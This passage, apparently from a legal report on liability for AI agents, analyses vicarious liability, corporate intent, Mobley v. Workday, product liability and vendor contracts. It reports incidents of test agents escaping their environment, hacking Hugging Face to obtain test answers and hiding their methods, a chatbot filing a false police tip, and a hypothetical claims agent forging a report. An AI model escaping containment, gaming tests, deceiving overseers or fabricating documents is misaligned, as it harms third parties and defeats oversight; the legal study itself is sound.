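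That approach worked because the programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output) and a person had chosen the extreme price in advance. When an AI agent works out its own offers, the court has much less to examine. Nobody who set up the family's agent had any belief about a $60,000 settlement. *Quoine* is an appellate ruling with strong authority in Singapore, but courts elsewhere need not follow it.

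### Why vicarious liability fits badly

Vicarious liability fits poorly when software replaces an employee, because the doctrine depends on an employee's tort and a program has no legal duties to break. Asking whether the program was negligent also makes little sense, because courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done and have no settled standard for a reasonable program.

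Scope of employment is also hard to apply to AI agents, because it depends partly on what the employee intended. If an insurer's AI claims agent starts sending customers' files to an outside website, a court would have to decide what the agent intended, or find another way to determine which of its acts are part of the insurer's business.

A court could avoid these problems by asking whether the act would have been a tort if a human handler had done it. If so, the insurer would pay, and claimants would be no worse off after the switch to AI agents. But the court would have to extend a doctrine that the Restatement reserves for persons, and comparing an agent with a human can be hard. An agent may catch a forged receipt that any handler would have missed, then misread a sentence that any handler would have understood. The court would have to decide whether to judge that one mistake or the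 agent's work as a whole.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that the supplier of AI hiring tools was an agent of the employers that used them. The court did not need to treat the AI itself as a legal person, because the supplier, as a company, already was one.

Without vicarious liability, someone harmed by an AI agent may have to prove that the deployer was itself negligent. The hypothetical insurer, for example, might have chosen an unsuitable vendor, tested the agents too little, let them make large decisions without review or ignored complaints. In *Moffatt*, Rivers inferred negligence with very little evidence about how the airline had managed its chatbot. A court hearing a $100,000 claim with expert witnesses would probably require more evidence.

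The insurer could respond that it tested the agents thoroughly, that they make no more mistakes than people did, and that it corrected the fault the same day. If the court agrees, the family loses the negligence claim. But the insurer's good training and supervision would not have been a defence if a human handler had made the same careless mistake.

The difference could be expensive for claimants. With 200 human handlers, the insurer is vicariously liable for the whole expected loss of $200,000 a year, assuming every victim sues. Suppose the fleet causes the same losses, but victims can prove the insurer's own negligence only half the time and have no other claim. The insurer's expected bill falls to $100,000, and its customers bear the rest. The insurer would save $100,000 a year in liability by switching to agents no safer than the people they replaced, and it would have little financial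 reason to be more careful than courts require.

Contract claims and the own-statement approach would narrow this gap for policyholders. They would help less when the victim has no relationship with the company and the harm comes from what the agent did rather than what it wrote, such as wrongly deleting another business's files.

### The defence that the AI acted on its own

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company in Air Canada's position could therefore not argue in a Californian court that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

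AB 316 is the law in California, so it has much more force there than a foreign small-claims decision. But it removes a defence and does not create a new right to sue. The claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame another party. The insurer could not defend itself by saying that the agent decided by itself, but it could still argue that it tested the agent for months and could not have foreseen what happened. Because the statute leaves such arguments open, it is not a substitute for vicarious liability.

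Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has taken a similar position on autonomy. The FTC enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson criticised companies for describing AI agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also thought it was too early for new laws, because regulators should first see whether product liability and consumer protection law are enough.

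Ferguson's comments on audit trails matter mainly as a sign of which cases the FTC may bring. Zweifel-Keegan goes rather far in suggesting that they create a de facto federal standard, since an official's remark at an event doesn't bind any court. News reports later that month said the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, partly over incidents in which agents had operated outside their test environments.

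In 2024 Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the agency later withdrew the order under his leadership. He objected to penalising the maker of a general-purpose tool for what its customers might do with it. The 2026 remark is about whoever uses the tool, so it is less of a reversal than it may appear.

Comparing an agent to a tool works well when an executive tells the fleet to reject every tenth valid claim. It works less well when an agent does something nobody told it to do, which is when a company is most likely to blame the agent. A civil court can still hold the company responsible for using the agent carelessly, or treat the agent's words as the company's own. Neither approach helps much with offences that require intent, a point the law professor Paul Ohm made about hacking laws at a Senate hearing on AI agents.

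## Wrongs that require a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require proof of what the accused knew or intended. So do some civil wrongs, such as fraud, and US courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. A company has no mind, so courts attribute to it the intent and knowledge of certain people who work for it. When an AI agent does something none of those people intended or knew about, there may be no offence.

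### Where a company's intent comes from

Under US federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The rule grew out of *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a railway company and its assistant traffic manager for paying illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The employee can be junior, and it is usually no defence that the company had banned the conduct. Prosecutors don't always have to identify the employee, but somebody must have had the required intent.

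In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court accepted that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know. If one clerk knows that a customer withdrew $6,000 and another knows that the same customer withdrew $5,000, the bank knows that the customer withdrew $11,000. Courts have been much less willing to find an intent to defraud by combining the states of mind of several innocent people.

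English law traditionally treats a guilty mind as the company's only if it belongs to someone who runs the company. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a supermarket's branch manager was too junior for his fault to count as Tesco's. Since December 2023, a company has also been criminally liable for fraud and other economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. A government bill introduced in 2025 was drafted to extend this rule to all offences, but a claims handler would still be too junior for their guilt to count as the company's.

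### What a fleet leaves to borrow

Suppose a human handler at the invented insurer forges an inspector's report to reject a valid $40,000 claim, hoping to meet a target for low payouts. The handler has committed fraud, and in the US so has the insurer, because the handler acted on the job and partly for the insurer's benefit. English law does not attribute the handler's intent to the insurer, but the handler can still go to prison.

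Suppose instead that an AI agent, instructed to close files quickly, fabricates the report. To convict the insurer, a US prosecutor must find an employee who committed the crime, and the agent is not an employee. The engineer who wrote the instructions wanted fast decisions and did not intend any forgery. The manager saw average payouts fall and thought the fleet was doing well. Neither knew that the report existed. Combining their knowledge doesn't help, because the only record that the report is false is in a log nobody has read. An English prosecutor would have even fewer people whose guilt could be attributed to the insurer.

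When agents replace the handler, the insurer still owes the $40,000 under the policy but is no longer criminally liable, because it was guilty only through the handler.

This means the insurer can still profit from forgery. If one in four cheated claimants discovers the forgery and recovers the $40,000, the insurer pays an average of $10,000 per forgery and keeps $30,000. To remove the profit, it would have to pay $160,000 for each forgery discovered, which is $120,000 on top of the claim. A criminal fine or punitive damages could make up the difference, but both usually require proof that someone had a guilty mind. Without them, the insurer has little financial reason to look for forgeries in its own files.

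### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to Senate testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had escaped their test environment and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (IAPS) dates the attack to 11–13 July and says OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July.

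If an OpenAI employee had done the same to cheat on a test, a prosecutor would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. The prosecutor would have to prove that the employee intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Someone who had broken out of a closed test and used other people's credentials would have little defence. OpenAI might also be guilty if the employee had been trying to help the company.

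Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of the incident, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But Ohm also testified that the hacking laws fit agents badly. The CFAA requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, as Zweifel-Keegan reports, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports Ohm's view that the intent standard was written for human perpetrators.

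A prosecutor might consider several groups of people at OpenAI. The staff who designed the test intended the agents to attack its targets, which did not include Hugging Face. Other staff ran the models without their usual safeguards, a decision that an article in Tech Policy Press stresses was intentional. But intending to remove a safeguard is different from intending to enter Hugging Face's computers. Anyone who ignored the warning signs reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) may have been reckless. However, the CFAA's offence of recklessly causing damage also applies only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

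Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagreed in part, arguing that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might behave that way, so later incidents are at least "knowing".

Kajunju's argument is stronger for recklessness than for intent. A company that has read about Hugging Face knows that its agents might break into somebody's system, but not that they are about to break into a particular one. Prosecutors can sometimes rely on wilful blindness instead of actual knowledge, but they would have to show that someone believed the access was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. A company that turned off its monitoring after a third break-in might meet that test, while one that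 improved its containment and had a fourth break-in anyway probably would not.

The CFAA is easier to apply when a company has chosen what its agent accesses. In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop its browser agent from helping users shop on Amazon, a decision that a commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest analyses. Perplexity had built the agent to visit sites like Amazon's, so the court did not have to look for intent in the software. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since taken up how computer-access laws apply to AI agents, according to Mondaq.

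A civil case against OpenAI faces a similar problem. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but the group still has to prove the elements of its claim, and the computer-access law covers people who *knowingly* access a computer. Negligence and product liability claims don't require proof of knowledge, and Ohm listed both as options.

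Britain may have the same gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of real-world cyber harm should be an offence.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

The same month, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

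Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. Knowingly giving them false information in order to implicate another person is a more serious crime. If a human invented a tip, the first crime would be fairly easy to prove, since the prosecutor would only have to show that the person had no information and knew it.

To convict someone at Anthropic, the prosecutor would have to show that the person knew at the time that Claude was sending the police an invented tip. The two-month delay suggests that nobody did. Finding out later would not be enough. The delay might support a complaint about poor monitoring, but that is a different wrong from lying to the police.

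This incident did much less harm than the one at Hugging Face, and few prosecutors would spend long on a single junk tip even if a person had sent it. Junk tips matter more if a fleet sends thousands of them. Police could charge a person who did that, and the charge would not require proof that any particular tip had wasted an officer's time.

### Judging conduct instead of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose replacing the search for a guilty mind with objective standards. These standards either compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done or presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. The people and organisations that design and use the AI would be responsible for meeting them. Ayres and Balkin also argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's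 duty of care.

A reasonableness standard would give a court plenty to examine in the Hugging Face case, including the missing safeguards, the earlier warnings and the days that passed before OpenAI noticed. In the Philadelphia case, a court could ask why Claude was able to submit forms to a live police site.

It works less well for the forged inspection report. If the insurer had tested its fleet thoroughly and sampled its files, it might count as having acted reasonably, and so not be liable. In the US, the same precautions would not have protected it from conviction if a human handler had forged the report. The insurer would therefore still be better off with agents, which is the outcome Ayres and Balkin want to prevent.

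Presuming intent has the opposite problem. Suppose the fleet writes 100,000 letters a year and one in 10,000 contains an invented fact. The insurer can foresee about ten false letters a year, so a court that presumed the insurer intended them could treat all ten as fraud, even though a human handler who made an honest mistake in one letter would not be a fraudster. The presumption might be tolerable in a claim for damages, but a criminal court should want better evidence before convicting anyone of dishonesty.

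Ohm's proposal goes further for the worst harms, recommending strict liability when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Liu adds damage to critical infrastructure to the list. Victims would not have to argue about intent, but the rule would probably not have covered either of the July incidents, and it would not cover the forged report.

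### Treating the agent's state as the company's

Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, would keep the requirement of intent but let the law find it in a company's algorithms too. Some philosophers of mind argue that a notebook someone constantly relies on can be part of that person's memory. Building on this, Diamantis argues that an algorithm can be part of a company's mind if the company relies on it to remember or decide things. The law could then treat the company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

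This approach fits the insurer's case well. The fleet makes the insurer's claims decisions, so a court could treat the fleet's forgery as the insurer's own, much as it would have treated a human handler's. The approach is harder to apply to the July incidents. A company that is testing a model to find out what it will do is not yet relying on the model's judgment, so OpenAI could argue that it was studying the agents and that they were not part of its own thinking. Treating the company as knowing everything in its logs would also give it another reason to keep fewer of them.

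A court would still have to decide the algorithm's state of mind. Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose attributing intent to AI systems without making them legal persons. A court could, for instance, infer an agent's aim from its instructions, its plan and its later actions, as juries already infer people's intentions from their behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, it could cite the days the agents spent trying to hide how they had completed their tasks, which would count against a human defendant.

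The inference can also help the company. In separate incidents in 2026, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude then attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If Claude's beliefs counted as Anthropic's, Anthropic could use its own mistake to argue that it did not know the access was unauthorised. A court would need to stop companies from benefiting from false information they had given their agents.

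Attributing intent to an agent is also not enough to punish anyone. A second rule has to hold the company liable for that intent, as Diamantis's does. The two rules together could restore the insurer's criminal liability in the US, but they would not supply a person who could go to prison, as the handler could have.

### Offences of failing to prevent

Britain has partly avoided the problem of corporate intent by punishing companies that fail to prevent certain crimes. Parliament did this for bribery in 2010 and for fraud in 2023. Under the fraud offence, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other "associated person" commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors don't have to show that any senior manager knew.

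If the insurer operated in England, this offence could cover the handler's forged report but not the agent's, because it requires a fraud by an associated person and an AI agent is not a person. Replacing the handlers with agents would therefore take the insurer outside a law that Parliament passed to make companies easier to convict.

Parliament could fix this by removing the need for a human fraudster. A company would commit the offence if its AI agent did something that would be fraud if a person did it knowingly, and the company lacked reasonable procedures to prevent it. The court would still have to decide whether a person who knowingly did the same thing would have committed fraud, but the main argument would be about testing, permissions and monitoring, which leave records. Companies might buy a compliance manual and treat it as a defence, so prosecutors would have to be willing to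 argue that a well-documented procedure was useless.

The closest US proposal is the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would amend the CFAA. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. In a case like Hugging Face, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing this, because it was running a hacking test, so its liability would depend on its safeguards. Users would be liable for reckless deployment. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, which would restore a personal penalty but apply it to the people in charge instead of whoever did the work.

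The bill covers only hacking, so the false tip and the forged report would fall outside it. Congress also remains divided over whether new laws are needed. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in early December, House Democrats were calling for new rules on AI companies while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

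## How the loss is divided between deployer and vendor

When a fleet wrongly denies a family's claim for a house fire, the insurer may have given it poor instructions, or the vendor may have supplied a poor product. The family usually can't tell which. They will probably sue the insurer, because its name is on the policy. In a US case about hiring software, however, a rejected job applicant sued only the vendor.

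### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not any of the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination.

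Workday replied that it only sells software, whereas federal discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies. But those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have handed it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants.

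Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and reject everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly do, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers that buy the tool don't know, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that Congress had included agents in the definition to close this kind of gap.

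Workday also relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), in which a federal appeals court held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two of these laws. The court reasoned that an employer that has to pay damages will quickly correct the supervisor. Lin thought this reasoning did not apply to Workday, because its customers allegedly lack tight control over its tools. Under *Miller*, applicants in that court's region could not have collected damages from a biased human supervisor under those two laws. Replacing the supervisor with software therefore doesn't remove anyone they could have collected from, and Lin's ruling may let them collect from the vendor as well as the employer.

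Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, because he had not alleged facts suggesting that it intended to. She also held that Workday is not an employment agency, since it does not find candidates for employers. The main claim left was disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. This claim does not require proof that anyone intended to discriminate.

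### What the 1.1 billion figure counts

Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed the age claim to proceed for a nationwide group. The group includes people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. For now, these people will only receive a notice inviting them to join, and Workday can later ask the court to break up the group.

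Workday argued that the group was too large, telling the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its platform during the period. Accounts of the case often repeat this figure. It counts applications, not people, and some of the plaintiffs have sent hundreds each. It also isn't adjusted for the limits on the group, such as the age limit and the requirement that Workday's AI assessed the application. Lin called it a rough estimate, and the size of the group is unknown.

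Workday also argued that the applicants' cases differ too much to be heard together, because employers use its features in different ways. Lin replied that the court can decide for everyone at once whether the AI puts older applicants at a disadvantage. A single answer is much harder to reach when people make the decisions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women, partly because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. An AI system that makes the same error everywhere harms more people, but they can sue together more easily, which restores some deterrence.

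In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend them. On 22 June she let the amended California claims proceed because Workday is headquartered in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. She also let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may penalise signs of illness such as gaps in employment, according to *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026).

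Workday denies the allegations and says it does not train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. Lin's rulings don't bind other judges, and two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. The age claim could therefore fail on appeal even if the agency theory survives.

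### Control over rules the employer cannot see

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) tries to fix a weak point in the agency theory. Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, a principal must have the right to control its agent. An employer that buys screening software cannot inspect the vendor's rules or supervise them as they run, so the vendor could argue that it is an independent contractor, not an agent.

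Chang replies that the right to control is what matters, even if the employer never uses it. Under the Restatement's comments, someone can be an agent even if the principal cannot direct their professional judgment. A client, for example, may not understand a lawyer's reasoning but can still fire the lawyer. An employer can likewise cancel Workday's contract, switch off features, audit the results or overrule a rejection. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for this arrangement, in which the employer keeps the right to control but the vendor makes the decisions.

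The comparison with professionals is persuasive, but the list of powers is too broad to establish agency. A company can also cancel its spreadsheet subscription or ignore what the spreadsheet shows, and nobody thinks that makes the spreadsheet's maker its agent.

Chang's test of "decisional weight" separates the two more clearly. A vendor whose software rejects people before any human looks at them is the employer's agent, while one that supplies a searchable database without scores is not. If the software only makes recommendations, whether the vendor is an agent depends on how recruiters use them. If recruiters almost never override the recommendations, the vendor is an agent, even though recruiters formally make the final decision. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is not the agent of an employer that runs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer.

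California adopted regulations with similar language in October 2025, defining an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, including through an automated system. Chang argues that Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers reached this position independently. The lawyers' agreement is weak evidence of that, since they had good reason to copy wording the judge had already accepted.

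The vendor that supplies the hypothetical insurer's fleet would probably meet the decisional-weight test, because its agents decide claims. But the family could not sue under the discrimination laws, so they would need to show that the vendor itself committed a tort. In states where a human adjuster owes policyholders no separate duty of care, the vendor could argue that it owes them none either.

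Treating the vendor as an agent could even help the insurer. Chang points out that an agent is not necessarily an employee, the kind of agent for whom the principal is vicariously liable. Companies are generally not liable for the torts of independent contractors, so an insurer could accept that the vendor was its agent and still deny responsibility for the vendor's carelessness, though it would still owe whatever the policy covers.

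### Product liability

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, often without proving that the maker was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A court can presume the defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, and may ease the burden of proof when the technology makes a claim excessively difficult to prove. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so an injured person may be able to sue both the company that built an agent and the developer of its model.

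The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. It does not cover pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or damage to property. This excludes the family with the burnt house, because the agent cost them only the payment, while the fire caused the property damage. It does not cover discrimination by itself either, so it would not have helped Mobley.

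The directive could apply if the insurer also ran a medical helpline for travellers and an agent told someone having a heart attack to rest at the hotel. Even then, it mainly makes manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable. An insurer that only used the agent would usually be liable under other law, if at all.

In the US, product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died to pursue product liability claims over a chatbot's design. But product liability generally excludes pure economic loss, so it would do little for people whose claims or job applications an agent wrongly rejects.

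The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft had one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. This liability seems to fit the Hugging Face break-in better than a family's rejected insurance claim. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, but the family are the insurer's customers, and the agent was doing the job the insurer gave it.

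### How contracts move the loss back

A court may divide a loss between vendor and deployer, but their contract can shift much of the vendor's share to the deployer. The standard terms that Salesforce, OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 generally limited the vendor's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. Large customers can negotiate different terms, and vendors revise their standard ones often.

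Suppose the insurer pays its vendor $2 million a year, and the model misreads one clause, causing a $100,000 loss in each of the 200 caseloads, or $20 million in total. Even if the vendor is entirely to blame, the insurer can recover at most $2 million and must bear at least $18 million itself. It may recover nothing, because vendors usually disclaim any promise that their models' output is accurate.

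The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to prevent the failure. If $300,000 of extra testing each year would lower the annual chance of failure by five percentage points, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million a year. The vendor would save at most $100,000 of that, which is less than the tests cost. The insurer would save at least $900,000, so it should be willing to pay the vendor to run the tests, but it needs a way to check that the vendor ran them properly. An employer has a similar problem with a handler who may not have read the file.

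Indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs if someone else sues it, can move still more of the loss. All three vendors promised in their standard terms to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but not against claims that an agent made a bad decision. Customers had to cover some claims against the vendor, including those that arose because the customer broke the vendor's rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies required human review of some high-stakes insurance decisions. An insurer that let a fleet built on their models reject insurance claims without human review could therefore have to pay the vendor's legal costs as well as its own.

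The cap does not bind the family, because they never signed the contract. If they have a valid claim against the vendor, they can recover the full amount. The vendor may then demand reimbursement from the insurer under an indemnity, just as an employer can in theory demand it from a worker.

Chang sees such bargaining as a strength, because the law puts liability on whoever makes the decision and the companies can then share the cost as they prefer. That works if the companies know the risks and can bargain over them. A small deployer that clicks "accept" on standard terms may take on the cost of errors it can neither see nor fix. Fellows advises employers to check what their vendors promise about bias testing, indemnities and audits.

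### How mock jurors assign blame

In the US, a jury may have to assign each party a percentage of the fault. A 2026 Colorado law requires fault to be divided between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases over automated decisions. Jurors may also blame the AI itself, which cannot pay damages.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the US to divide such blame among the victim, the company that offered the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Participants, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, each received two of four stories, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI agent that deleted business data. The study calls the company the "deployer", but it corresponds to the vendor in the insurer example, and the user to the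 insurer.

About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the blame in at least one story. They did so more often when the vendor had helped cause the harm. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again among the other three.

How people reassign the AI's share of the fault can change how much the victim recovers. Three participants had each given the victim 10% of the fault, the vendor 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One then moved all the AI's share to the vendor. Another spread it roughly in proportion, which raised the victim's share to 12%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and cut the vendor's to 30%. If the loss were $100,000 and the court reduced the award by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would be entitled to $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000, respectively.

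Of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of that blame to the victim or the user instead of the vendor. But that figure includes people who simply scaled up everyone's share. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues found such a shift in 26 of 95 responses (27%), which is the better measure unless one thinks the vendor should take all of the AI's blame. No group answered twice without the new instruction, so some responses may have changed only because people reconsidered.

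In a third round, participants saw how their percentages would affect the payout. Some learned about rules with sharp cut-offs, such as one that pays victims nothing if they are at least 50% at fault. Few people changed their answers enough to cross a cut-off (10 of 258 responses from people who had learned about such a rule, and 3 of 131 from people who had not).

The researchers propose joint and several liability for companies and users that carelessly supply or use generative AI. A victim could then collect the whole award from either one, which would help if jurors shifted blame to a user who had no money, but not if they shifted it to the victim. The researchers take the third round as evidence that jurors would rarely invent fault to reach a company that can pay. That is plausible, but reading a few paragraphs in an online survey is a poor substitute for hearing witnesses and arguing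 with other jurors.

### Dividing liability by who planned the harmful means

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a more structured division of fault, based on who planned the step that caused the harm. In one example, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent chose to pursue that goal through a sponsorship, and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for it while he slept.

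Yao compares the man using the agent to a client who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would therefore fall mainly on the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. The man would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent authority to spend.

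The division of liability changes when a person carries out a plan the AI suggested. Lawyers who cite a chatbot's fictitious cases in court filings are mainly at fault if the chatbot displayed an instruction to check its citations. The developer may share the blame if the chatbot presented made-up sources as real. If the agent departs entirely from its user's goal, as when a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm, Yao would release the user from liability and make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

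In the earlier example of the forged inspector's report, the insurer had told its fleet to close files quickly, and the agent chose to do so by forgery. Under Yao's approach, a court would look at the safeguards. If the vendor's product had no check before an agent put a new document on file, the vendor would bear most of the fault. If the insurer had switched that check off, the insurer would bear more of it. This seems a sensible way to divide a loss between two companies, because it makes whichever one could most easily have stopped the forgery pay.

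The contractor comparison is less convincing, because it favors deployers that give vague instructions. An insurer that tells a human handler to close files quickly is vicariously liable if the handler does it carelessly. Under Yao's rule, an insurer that gives an agent fleet the same instruction could blame the vendor for the method. Yao limits this by holding users partly responsible when they knowingly grant broad autonomy, but a court would have to apply that limit strictly to an insurer that had replaced its whole claims department.

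Yao's framework also leaves a gap when an agent abandons its goal. It would replace the user's liability with the developer's strict product liability, which usually does not cover pure economic loss. Someone who lost only money might have to prove negligence or go unpaid. Yao acknowledges that the framework is untested against court decisions and depends on detailed logs, which a likely defendant often controls.

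### Chains of agents from several suppliers

So far the fleet has come from one vendor, but an agent can also hand work to agents that other companies built. Suppose the insurer's planner agent asks another company's weather agent whether there was a storm on the date of a claim. The weather agent asks a third company's agent to read a scanned report. That agent misreads the date, the weather agent answers that there was no storm, and the planner rejects a valid claim.

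Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that existing rules fit such chains badly. Product liability rules for components assume a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but here the agents chose each other during the task. Vicarious liability depends on someone having authorised the work, and the insurer may not know the document reader was involved. California's AB 316 stops all three companies from blaming their AI's autonomy, but it does not determine how they should share the loss, and each can still blame the other two.

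Contracts make the problem worse, because the insurer may have signed one only with the planner's vendor. Suppose the document reader's maker earned $2,000 from these lookups over the year and capped its liability at that amount. If the misread date led the planner to reject every claim from a major storm, the loss could be $20 million, but the document reader's maker would owe its business customer at most $2,000. It would have little reason to improve its agent unless the victims could sue it directly.

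Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. Under the presumption, victims would know whom to sue, and the developer would have a reason to restrict which other agents the coordinating agent can use. But the developer could rebut the presumption only by showing which agent made the mistake, and most of these systems do not keep a record of what their agents passed to each other.

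## Tracing a harm to one agent, one instruction and one person

A penalty makes someone more careful only if it depends on what they did. When 200 people handled the insurer's claims, each file had a handler's name on it, so a manager who found a skipped document knew whom to dismiss. When the fleet skips a document, somebody has to work out which copy skipped it, what instructions and access that copy had, and who at the insurer or the vendor chose them. Otherwise the insurer can pay the family but can't penalize, or even correct, the right person.

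### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide this problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties an AI agent's act to a responsible human, much as banking rules tie a payment to a known customer. Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals, so that the law can penalise it directly.

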